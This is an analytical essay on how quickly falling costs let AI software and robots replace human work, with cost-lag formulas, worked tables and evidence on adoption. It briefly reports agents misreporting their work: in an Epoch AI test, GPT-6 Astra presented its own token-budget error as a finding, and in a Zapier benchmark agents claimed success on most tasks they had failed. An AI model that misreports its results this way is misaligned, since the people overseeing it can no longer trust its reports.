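When a company improves a model that runs on its own servers, it can offer the new version to every customer the same day on chips it already has, so the saving applies to all the machines in use. A better robot design lowers costs only for people who buy a new robot. Factories installed about 600,000 arms in 2025 and had around 5 million in use, so even if every buyer chose the new design, it would make up only about an eighth of the arms in use after a year.

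Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, and customers had put 100 trillion tokens through its API by December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That averages 4.3 billion tokens a minute, about 14% of Google's API traffic in the third quarter, though the true share is probably a little lower because total traffic has been growing. The new model gained roughly as large a share in 16 days as a new robot arm could gain in a year.

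### Could machines catch up?

The gap could be narrower for humanoids, one reason being that they are at the start of their experience curve, when output doubles quickly. If output keeps doubling every six months, it will double ten times in five years and reach about 16 million robots a year in 2030. If each doubling cuts the cost of a robot by 13%, the cost would fall by 75% over those five years. The cost of a language-model ability that gets 4x cheaper a year falls that much in one year. If robot output instead reaches only the 606,000 that the market research firm GGII expects for 2030, it will double about once a year, and costs will fall about 14% annually.

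The learning rate could also rise if humanoids become standard mass products. Wilson (2023), in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation*, summarises evidence that small, cheap, modular energy technologies spread faster and "learn quicker" than large ones. A humanoid that works in spaces built for people might also need little adaptation to each site. But humanoids are also complex, which the design-complexity model associates with slower cost declines. Passenger cars, which are complex and made in very large numbers, are perhaps a better comparison than solar panels. Among Indian manufacturers, cars became only 11% cheaper with each doubling of output.

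Better software may do more to close the gap than cheaper manufacturing. If a job needs a $100,000 robot today and new software lets a $12,500 robot do it, the price of that physical ability falls 8x, even if neither robot's price changes. Manufacturers could also send the software to robots they have already sold. Repeated gains like this could, for a while, make physical abilities cheaper about as fast as AI software gets cheaper. The gains would stop once the cheapest robot strong and durable enough for the job was already doing it. After that, only cheaper hardware would lower the price.

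AI may also speed up hardware design by proposing better designs or simulating more of them before anyone builds a prototype. In McNerney and colleagues' terms, designers would make more attempts per year and choose them better than at random. This would probably help least where simulation is unreliable, as with robot hands that grip soft or slippery objects. The same tools are already speeding up software development. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If AI accelerates both hardware and software research, the gap could stay the same or widen.

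### Could AI price declines slow?

Developers may find it hard to keep shrinking models without losing ability. Gundlach and colleagues looked at the best score available below a fixed price, and on the science exam GPQA Diamond, that score has levelled off. Conventional "dense" open-weight models, which use all their weights for every token, seemed to stall at around 40% wrong answers.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time, did better, but Gundlach and colleagues suspect that each "expert" also has a minimum size. A small model can store only so many facts, which may explain why the limit shows up on a test of scientific knowledge. But on the mathematics benchmark, models costing $0.10 took only about three months to match those costing $1.00. A minimum size may therefore matter much more for some abilities than for others.

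Demand could also grow faster than the supply of chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x a year, while demand for tokens was growing roughly 10x. It therefore expected the price of tokens from large models to rise. It also expected smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best, so a shortage need not raise the price of an existing ability. The demand figure is very uncertain, and the prices businesses paid for tokens fell later that year.

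In the long run, AI companies may not be able to keep increasing their research budgets as fast as they have. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Once they have most of it, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI also describes an argument that growth will slow as easy technical gains run out and most potential customers have adopted AI. Slower growth in token volumes would not by itself raise the price of an ability, but it could leave less money for the research that lowers that price.

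If algorithmic progress stopped and margins stayed the same, better chips would still cut the price by about 23% a year, almost exactly the rate for a robot with a 13% learning rate and two doublings a year. The two rates would meet at that level only if AI research stopped producing savings while robot makers kept doubling their output every six months. That combination seems unlikely within the next few years, though the gap could narrow a good deal without it.

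## How long a lag do the two rates predict?

A rate of decline gives a cost lag only in combination with a starting gap, meaning how many times more the machine costs than a person on the capability date. If the machine costs C0 on that date and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, it costs C0/f^t after t years. Setting this equal to W, what a person costs for the same work, and solving for t gives

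cost lag = ln(C0/W) / ln(f)

If C0 is already below W, the lag is zero. If a price falls by a fraction d each year, f is 1/(1 − d), so a 15% annual decline gives an f of about 1.18.

Suppose a language model can first do a task at a cost of $50,000 (the starting price in Epoch AI's example of rebuilding a web interface), and a person would do it for $500. The model's cost falls to $500 in two years if it drops 10x a year, and in 2.9 years if it drops 5x a year. At 1.7x a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest band of science-exam scores, it takes 8.7 years.

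Now suppose a robot's labour costs $60 an hour when it first does a job that pays $20. The gap is only 3x, but closing it takes about 27 years if the robot's cost falls 4% a year, nearly 7 years at 15%, and just over 2 years at 40%. The 4% is roughly how fast the list prices of industrial arms fell between 1990 and 2005. The 15% is close to the yearly fall in Unitree's cost of making a four-legged robot. The 40% is Goldman Sachs's estimate for humanoids in a single year, and is unlikely to last.

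| Starting gap | 10x a year | 5x a year | 1.7x a year | 40% a year | 15% a year | 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 2.1 years | 2.2 years | 6.8 years | 27 years |
| 10x | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 4.5 years | 14 years | 56 years |
| 100x | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 8.7 years | 9.0 years | 28 years | 113 years |

The starting gap can matter as much as the rate. A 100x gap that shrinks 10x a year and a 3x gap that shrinks 40% a year both close in about two years. The slowest of these software rates, 1.7x a year, is a 41% annual decline, so its column is nearly the same as the column for the fastest robot rate, 40%.

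Errors in the assumed starting gap also change the predicted lag far more when prices fall slowly. If the true gap is twice what the forecaster assumed, the lag grows by less than four months when prices fall 10x a year, but by more than four years when they fall 15% a year and by 17 years when they fall 4% a year. This is a problem for robot forecasts because nobody yet knows what the first robot able to do most physical jobs will cost.

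Wage growth has a similar effect. If pay rises 3% a year, f is multiplied by 1.03. That shortens the two-year lag in the cognitive example by about nine days, but it cuts the 27-year robot lag to less than 16 years. At 4% a year, nearly half of the closing of the gap comes from rising pay.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is wrong for language models. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75x a year at first and 4.7x a year two years later. If the logarithm of the rate falls linearly from the first value to the second over those two years, the 100x gap closes in about 1.4 years. At a constant 4.7x a year, it would take three years.

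### What makes up a robot's hourly cost

A robot's hourly cost depends on much more than its price:

hourly cost = [P/(L × h) + M + S/n] / q

P is the robot's price including installation, L is its working life in years, and h is the hours it works per year. M is the hourly cost of upkeep and energy. S is the hourly cost of a supervisor who looks after n robots, and q is the robot's speed relative to a person's.

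The $60 figure could arise as follows. The $100,000 price for a current humanoid comes from the investment firm William Blair, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $100,000 over 2.5 years of 2,000 hours | $20 |
| Upkeep | A fifth of the purchase price each year | $10 |
| Supervision | One technician at $30 an hour for three robots | $10 |
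| Total per hour of robot time | | $40 |
| Total per hour of human work replaced | Robot works at two thirds of a person's speed | $60 |

Cheaper hardware lowers only the $45 of the $60 that pays for purchase and upkeep, assuming upkeep is mostly replacement parts. The other $15 pays for supervision, which rises and falls with wages. To get the total down to $20, the hardware part has to fall from $45 to $5, a factor of nine instead of three. If it falls 15% a year, that takes 13.5 years, twice as long as the simple formula predicts. If each technician could look after only two robots, supervision alone would cost $22.50, and the robot would never become cheaper than the worker. With ten robots per technician, the robot would become cheaper in about six and a half years.

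If a software update brought the robot up to a person's speed, its cost would drop at once from $60 to $40 per hour of work replaced, and the remaining wait at 15% a year would be just under 7 years. Software that lets the robot work with less supervision would help in the same way.

Running a robot for more hours a day may reduce its hourly cost less than it appears to. If the robot lasts a fixed number of years however much it is used, a second shift halves the purchase cost per hour. But if it wears out after 5,000 hours of use, a second shift only means replacing it sooner, and the purchase cost per hour stays the same.

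William Blair expects humanoid prices to fall to between $20,000 and $30,000, and operating costs to drop below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. It gives no breakdown, but with a $25,000 robot and the other assumptions above, an hour of work would still cost about $26. Getting that below $10 would require a robot as fast as a person and more than twelve robots per technician, or a much longer working life. The forecast may leave out the cost of supervision.

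Falling prices also give robot buyers a reason to wait that token buyers do not have. A company pays for tokens as it uses them, so it can switch to AI on the day AI becomes cheaper than workers and still benefit from every later price cut. A company that buys a robot on the day it breaks even is stuck with that price for the robot's whole life, while a competitor that waits a year gets a cheaper machine. The faster robot prices fall, the stronger the reason to wait, so robots probably have to be clearly cheaper than workers before most companies buy them. Renting would shift much of this problem from the user to the robot's owner.

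The cost lag ended long ago for other factory jobs besides spot welding. In the case studies behind Thunder Said Energy's *Industrial robot costs*, the average installation cost $130,000, replaced 1.3 full-time jobs and paid for itself in a year and a half. The International Federation of Robotics counts a robot as in use for twelve years, and over that time the cost comes to about $4 per hour of human work replaced, before upkeep. Companies presumably installed robots where the savings were largest, so a robot in a typical factory job would save less. But Thunder Said Energy's conclusion that the main limit is what robots can do, rather than what they cost, seems right for this kind of work.

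### When only part of the cost falls quickly

As with a robot's parts, the share of a system's cost that falls slowly eventually determines how fast the total falls, and the effect is stronger when the rest of the cost is computing. For example, a system might cost $40 an hour, with $25 for computing that gets 5x cheaper each year and $15 for hardware that gets 10% cheaper each year.

| Year | Computing | Hardware | Total | Fall in total over the year |
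|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25.00 | $15.00 | $40.00 | |
| 1 | $5.00 | $13.50 | $18.50 | 54% |
| 2 | $1.00 | $12.15 | $13.15 | 29% |
| 3 | $0.20 | $10.94 | $11.14 | 15% |
| 4 | $0.04 | $9.84 | $9.88 | 11% |

The total cost falls by more than half in the first year, but by the fourth year it is falling at almost the same rate as the hardware cost. A forecaster who extended the first year's rate of decline would expect a cost below $2 in year four.

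How much this matters depends on the wage. The system becomes cheaper than a $20 worker after about ten months, while the decline still comes mainly from computing. Undercutting a $10 worker takes nearly four years, because by then only the hardware is still getting noticeably cheaper. The split between computing and hardware also matters. If the same $40 were $15 of computing and $25 of hardware, undercutting the $20 worker would take about 2.3 years.

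Cognitive work can also have a part that does not get cheaper, such as a person's time to check the result. If the cost of the rest falls 10x a year, this fixed cost adds little to the lag unless it is nearly as large as what a person charges for the whole task. In the $500 task, if checking costs $100, the AI has to do the rest for $400, and the wait grows from 2 years to 2.1. If checking costs $450, the wait is 3 years. The fixed cost also limits the eventual saving, which could never exceed $50 in the second case.

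### Tasks that AI does more cheaply from the start

If AI costs less than a person on the capability date, the remaining delay is the same whether token prices then fall by a factor of 2 or 10 a year.

This may be the usual case for AI agents. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, and that there are relatively few tasks an agent can do but at a higher cost. The paper's explanation is that spending more on an agent soon stops improving the results, while spending more on people keeps helping for longer.

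An experiment at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents and where Cunningham works, gives some support to the idea. METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the agent. It tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran six expensive attempts by AI agents, starting from a record set in March 2026.

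The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, which corresponds to a speed-up of at most about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and then stalled.

Cost still matters here, since someone with $2,000 to spend might do better with an agent and someone with $20,000 should hire a person. But METR found that cheaper agents would have moved the horizon only slightly, and would probably not have raised the largest speed-up reached, because the agents had run out of improvements they could find. The capability date for larger improvements had not arrived, so no price decline could bring them closer. The human cost estimate is rough, and the experiment covers one problem and excludes people working with agents, which may be the better option.

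Those runs also show that cognitive work can depend on slowly improving hardware. Computing for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. A given amount of computing therefore gets about 33% cheaper each year. That is faster than the 23% implied by the older estimate used earlier, but far slower than the 5x annual fall in the cost of tokens. If experiments make up 80% of the cost and tokens the rest, the total falls 42% in the first year and 36% in the second.

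AI's early cost advantage may not last for harder tasks. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the well-known charts of agents completing longer and longer tasks don't show what the work costs. If an agent costs a tenth as much as a person on the hardest tasks it can do today, and that ratio tripled every year, then in about two years agents would cost more than people on the tasks they had just become able to do. The lag would then depend again on how fast prices fall. The price of using agents on the hardest tasks they can do has at least tripled each year, but the ratio should rise more slowly because people also take longer over harder tasks.

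### An earlier forecast for computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made one of the first attempts to turn assumed cost declines into dates at which automation would pay. They studied computer vision, AI that interprets images, and worked in four steps:

1. They searched the US government's database of occupations and found 414 tasks that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products for damage.
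2. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be, and received nine answers per task on average.
3. They estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years. Engineering cost $1.765 million at the start and $242,840 a year in maintenance. Training data and computing came on top, with a cost that rose steeply with the required accuracy.
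4. They compared this with what each firm paid its workers for the task over the same five years.

Only 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to tasks that were worth automating, because most firms were too small. For example, a bakery with five bakers could save about $14,000 a year by automating the inspection of ingredients. At Svanberg and colleagues' discount rate of 5%, the engineering alone would cost the equivalent of about $631,000 a year over the system's life. The cost therefore starts at about 45 times the savings, even though running the model costs almost nothing.

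Svanberg and colleagues then assumed that the total cost of a system would fall by 10%, 20% or 50% a year from 2022. At 50%, automation would be cheaper than people for half of the work by 2026, but people would still be cheaper for some tasks in 2042. At 10%, automation would be cheaper for less than half of the work even in 2042. Costs falling by 50% a year drop sixteenfold in four years. By the lag formula, the same drop, and so the point where automation is cheaper for half of the work, would take about 12 years at 20% and 26 years at 10%. The bakery needs a 45-fold drop, which would take 5.5 years at 50%, 17 at 20% and 36 at 10%.

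The 5x or 10x yearly fall in language model costs doesn't belong in this calculation, because it applies to using a finished model, while most of the cost here was building one. Svanberg and colleagues recognised this, and expected the slowest-improving part of the cost to set the overall pace. Their cost figures are also uncertain, because their engineering estimate for every task came from a single project, which forecast demand and did not involve images.

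The largest change since then is that many tasks may no longer need their own system. A general model that handles both images and text can often look for an object that the user describes in words, without special training. Svanberg and colleagues considered such models but thought they were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely, partly because firms keep their images private and partly because they expected progress to slow. Privacy is still an obstacle. For example, one manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs, and a general model may never have seen those parts.

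Al-Hamadani (2025), in *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?*, compared a specialised detector with a general model for recognising 100 kinds of object. Training the detector cost $11,616, mostly for labelling images by hand, while the general model cost $0.00025 per image and nothing upfront. The detector became cheaper only after about 55 million images. But it was right 91.2% of the time, against 68.5% for the general model, so a buyer who needed 90% accuracy could not have used the general model. The break-even figure could also easily change, because it leaves out most of the engineering that dominated Svanberg and colleagues' costs and depends on a token price that keeps changing.

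Svanberg and colleagues' own variations better show how much the one-off cost matters. When they changed cost assumptions separately, including cutting engineering costs by 80%, the share worth automating never rose above 33%. It rose to 49% when data and computing were free and a small engineering team cost $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year. If one system could do a given task for the whole country, the share was 88% even at full cost.

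*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found an even larger effect of sharing. Its model let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Firms that built their own systems would automate 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. If all the firms in an industry group shared a system, they would automate 96.7%. The 10.8% figure is less than half of the earlier 23%. Giving firms more options can hardly explain that drop, so it probably reflects other changes to the cost model, and neither figure deserves much trust as a precise estimate. In both studies, spreading the cost of development over many users increases automation more than years of ordinary price declines do.

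A general model sold to everyone is a shared system of this kind, but each firm still has to pay to fit it into its own work. At Al-Hamadani's price, checking 1,000 images a day would cost the bakery about $90 a year. Its savings would justify spending up to about $64,000 over five years on cameras, installation and maintenance, so the cost lag could already be over if the model is accurate enough. The bakery would still have to use the 6% of five people's time it saves to reduce its wage bill, which is hard without employing fewer bakers.

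## How long has cognitive automation taken to go from capability to use?

If AI is cheaper than a person as soon as it can do a task, the cost-lag formula predicts no delay before it is used. This seems to be true of much office work, so the time AI has taken to spread through offices shows how much delay comes from causes other than price.

### Software development and translation

The dates are clearest for software. GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code as a programmer types, was released to the general public in June 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November, according to Okta, which runs login systems for businesses. Copilot cost individuals $10 a month, which a programmer paid $60 an hour earns in ten minutes.

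Models became able to do whole tasks about three years later. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of around 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders compared the models' work with people's, as Axios reported in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In software development they usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens at the time, so half a million tokens cost $5, which the same programmer earned in five minutes. The cost lag was therefore zero at both dates.

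By November 2026 Anthropic was saying that Claude had written over 90% of its new code, as Linford (2026) notes in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*. That was nearly four and a half years after Copilot's release and 14 months after GDPval's. Anthropic is about the most favourable employer for fast adoption, because it makes the model, its staff know how to use it, and it does not have to send its code to an outside supplier.

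The share of code that AI writes also differs from the share of work it does, because programmers still decide what to build and check the result. If writing code takes a third of a programmer's week, automating 90% of it frees 30% of the week, minus any extra time spent on review. Building a large program without human help is harder still for AI. In the MirrorCode benchmark, models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best score was 56% in the summer of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

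Translation is harder to date, because free machine translation existed for years before it was good enough for most professional work. The evidence on its spread is also about jobs rather than the share of text that machines translate. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades. It names translators and copywriters as two of the few occupations that had already lost substantial numbers of jobs by 2025.

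### Trying AI, using it and handing work over

People and firms can use AI without using it for much of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The study's estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI made people about 25% more productive while they were using it. Basic chatbots were free, so price probably did little to keep the hours low.

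Some of the most detailed figures on business adoption come from Ramp, a corporate-card company. Its index draws on payments by more than 40,000 firms and counts a firm as an adopter when it pays for an AI product (LPL, *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here*). Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* puts the share of adopters at 45% in November 2025. Its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) puts the share at 50.4% in March 2026, nearly double the level at the start of 2025, but also gives a US government estimate of 18.9%.

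The gap between 50.4% and 18.9% is large, but both figures could be right. Ramp counts a firm with 500 employees as an adopter if one of them has a paid subscription. Firms that choose a young financial-technology company for their cards are probably also keener than most on new software. But the index misses free tools, which lowers its figure. An official survey avoids the bias towards one company's customers, although the person who fills it in may not know what colleagues use. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the economy as a whole.

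Spending gives a better idea of how heavily firms use AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that firms in the top 1% spent $7,205 per employee in August 2026. Over a year, that would be about $86,000, more than most American workers earn. About half of Ramp's customers pay for AI, but Ramp says these few firms provide the vast majority of the AI companies' revenue from businesses.

Ramp now tracks this intensity as well as adoption. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* attributes this to the share of businesses using AI "rapidly approaching 100%". That is hard to reconcile with the August figures, which show 43.8% of businesses paying Anthropic and 39.8% paying OpenAI, with both shares up less than half a percentage point in a month.

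Workers may also use AI often without giving it whole tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that, in Epoch's polling, people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American adults who use generative AI | August 2024 | 40% |
| American working hours that involve generative AI | August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% |
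| Businesses that pay for AI (Ramp) | March 2026 | 50.4% |
| Businesses that use AI (US government) | March 2026 | 18.9% |
| New code at Anthropic that Claude wrote | November 2026 | over 90% |

The figures differ too much to form a trend, but they show why one person can say a technology has spread very fast while another says it has hardly spread at all.

Adoption has followed capability more closely than price. Ramp noted that the rapid rise in 2025 coincided with a marked improvement in the models, and that adoption flattened once its effect faded. Adoption then grew more slowly in 2026, even though token prices were falling. This evidence is weak because many of the price cuts came only around the time of Ramp's August figures. Still, a firm that was not paying $20 a month for an assistant was probably not waiting for cheaper tokens.

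Price affects which model a firm uses and how much. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Ramp's economist told Phillips that the firms that use AI most are also slowing their spending fastest, even as token use surges.

### What happened when Epoch AI tested models on its own work

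Most benchmarks give a model everything it needs to produce one well-defined result. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks of office work, including GDPval, and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for even high scores to mean that AI could do a whole job.

To test something closer to a real job, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks that its own staff do regularly (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

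The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Someone who knows the work could spot either fault, but only by looking closely.

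*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November 2026, and none met the employee standard either. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, was more impressed after trying Fable 5.2 before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he called it "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but added that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs. His view and Hong's are compatible, since a model can do expert work on most attempts and still be too unreliable for an employer to leave unsupervised.

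The test's eleven tasks come from one research organisation, so they are weak evidence about accounting or insurance. The test also differs from real work, where employees would get feedback after a poor first draft. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Dropping such tasks helps them track the work AI still cannot do, but it makes the test understate how much AI has already taken over.

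The result for the removed task may be the most useful for estimating the lag. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work, so the lag after the model became good enough was short. But its staff study AI for a living, and a wrong chart does them little harm.

Agents score even lower on other tests of long or messy work. The Remote Labor Index measures how many paid projects from freelance platforms they can complete to a professional standard. The best agent completed 2.5% in late 2025 and still less than 5% by mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Models have improved since, so the current figure may be higher.

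In AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis, AI models work on projects built from thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Such a strict standard can understate the quality of the work. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. But customers often need everything to be right, and finding the mistakes, which average two per task in this example, can take a while.

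### Checking, liability and company data

Whether an agent still saves money once a person has checked its work depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose a person charges W for a task. An agent attempts it at a cost of a, a person checks the result at a cost of k, and the work is good enough with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The expected cost is

a + k + (1 − p)W

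and this is lower than W only if p is greater than (a + k)/W.

*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If a person charges $100 for a comparable task and checking costs $30, the agent has to succeed 57% of the time to be worth using. That threshold falls to 33% if the agent's price drops tenfold, and to 30% if the agent is free. After the first tenfold drop, further price cuts hardly matter, but better reliability or quicker checking would still save money. People can often repair a bad draft instead of starting again, which lowers these thresholds.

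A firm cannot cut the cost of checking an agent's work by asking the agent whether it succeeded. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, tests whether agents complete workflows across several of them. In one analysis reported on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Claude Opus claimed success in 72% of the cases where it had failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

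If no one checks the model's answers, the firm pays for any mistake. If one answer in 200 contains an error that costs $20,000 in compensation or lost business, errors add $100 to the average cost of a task, as much as the person in the example charges for doing it. People make expensive mistakes too, so the firm should compare the model's error rate with theirs. But an employer has had years to learn how often its staff make mistakes, and has very little experience with a model that its supplier replaces every few months.

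Narayanan and Kapoor point out that errors in customer service matter far less than those of a driverless car, but are still serious enough that companies cannot simply let AI agents learn by trial and error on real customers.

Limited access to information causes a separate delay. Much of what employees know about their company is not written down, so a model cannot read it. Firms may not want to give an AI company their sensitive data, and in fields such as healthcare the law can forbid it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to learn from practice separately in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks.

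### A cheap technology that spread slowly

Courts, insurers and welfare agencies have long used formulas to predict how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 such uses for an earlier paper. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked factors. Institutions rarely use more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and Narayanan and Kapoor found none that used transformers, the networks behind language models.

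Running either kind of model costs very little per case, so running costs can hardly explain a delay of decades. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly blame safety, because developers find it harder to predict how a complex model will behave in untested conditions. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital records software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often the treatment for sepsis. The model had therefore partly learned to detect that a doctor had already diagnosed sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has yet to diagnose it.

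Regulation requires some of this caution. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

Two things weaken the example. Institutions may have kept the old formulas because the new methods predicted people's behaviour only slightly better, in which case they lost little by waiting. The Epic tool was already sending alerts to doctors, so the hospitals that used it had not been cautious enough. Automated trading also spread through stock markets before all its dangers were known. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the sudden market crash of 2010, which led to new curbs. High-frequency trading is thought to have contributed to that crash. Caution seems to have slowed the use of AI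 in some high-stakes fields but to have come late in others.

### Do organisations set the pace, or do the models?

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people and firms decide to use the products, and use spreads as organisations and laws adapt. A better model directly speeds up only the first step. Their main historical example is electricity, which made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved a factory little. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

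Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that technologies spread faster now than they used to. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three years. But computers were expensive, while people could use a chatbot for free, and the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each. They think that by some measures AI may have spread more slowly.

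An office needs little new equipment to adopt AI, since most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. A factory switching to electricity had to buy motors and sometimes rebuild. AI can also do some of the work of installing itself. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that social media recommendation systems still need about a million lines of ordinary code around the AI model. That was a good argument for expecting slow deployment when people wrote all the code, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, so the step from model to product should also be getting shorter.

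The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a stronger version of this reply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy straight away, and that a human-level AI could do the same. Patel adds that such an AI would be easier to take on than a person, since it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes. He concludes that current AI has spread slowly because it lacks the necessary abilities, and he calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope".

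The test results support Patel on current models. Even with the messages and files provided in AA-Briefcase, models seldom finished the work properly. They also learn less than a new employee does. By July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that models improved with experience when they played a complicated board game repeatedly. If the required standard includes these abilities, the capability date for many whole jobs has not arrived, so their deployment lag has not begun.

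The comparison with immigrants also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A fully skilled foreign surgeon or lawyer often cannot practise until a licensing body approves them, which may take years. An equally skilled AI would face at least that barrier, along with unsettled questions about who is liable for its mistakes.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says it thinks Narayanan and Kapoor overestimate how careful people are. Its main example is an update to the chatbot Grok that made it call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took Grok down, and millions of people went on using it to check facts after it returned. This shows that individuals will accept an unreliable tool when it is free and mistakes do them little harm. It is weaker evidence of how a bank would behave, since a bank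 would have to answer to a regulator. The group's larger disagreement is about capability, because it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become able enough that present limits no longer matter.

In a discussion published in Asterisk as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, suggested testing which side is right by looking at how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulated environments, carries over to messier tasks like booking flights. If it carries over well, developers don't need to gather experience separately in every industry, and one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons for expecting delay disappears. She admits that such a test is hard to build because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on.

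Where AI already performs a task to the required standard, how long adoption takes probably depends on how much else has to change. A publisher that buys translations from freelancers can send its next text to a model without changing the rest of its business. A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients has to change who sees them, who signs the record and who is responsible for mistakes, and cheaper tokens will not speed up those changes.

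## How long has physical automation taken to go from capability to use?

Machines have spread slowly through physical work. This seems to support the cost-lag formula, which predicts waits of years or even decades between capability and use because robot prices fall so slowly. But for driverless taxis, probably the best-documented case, most of the delay came before the car could do the job at all.

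### Driverless cars before 2020

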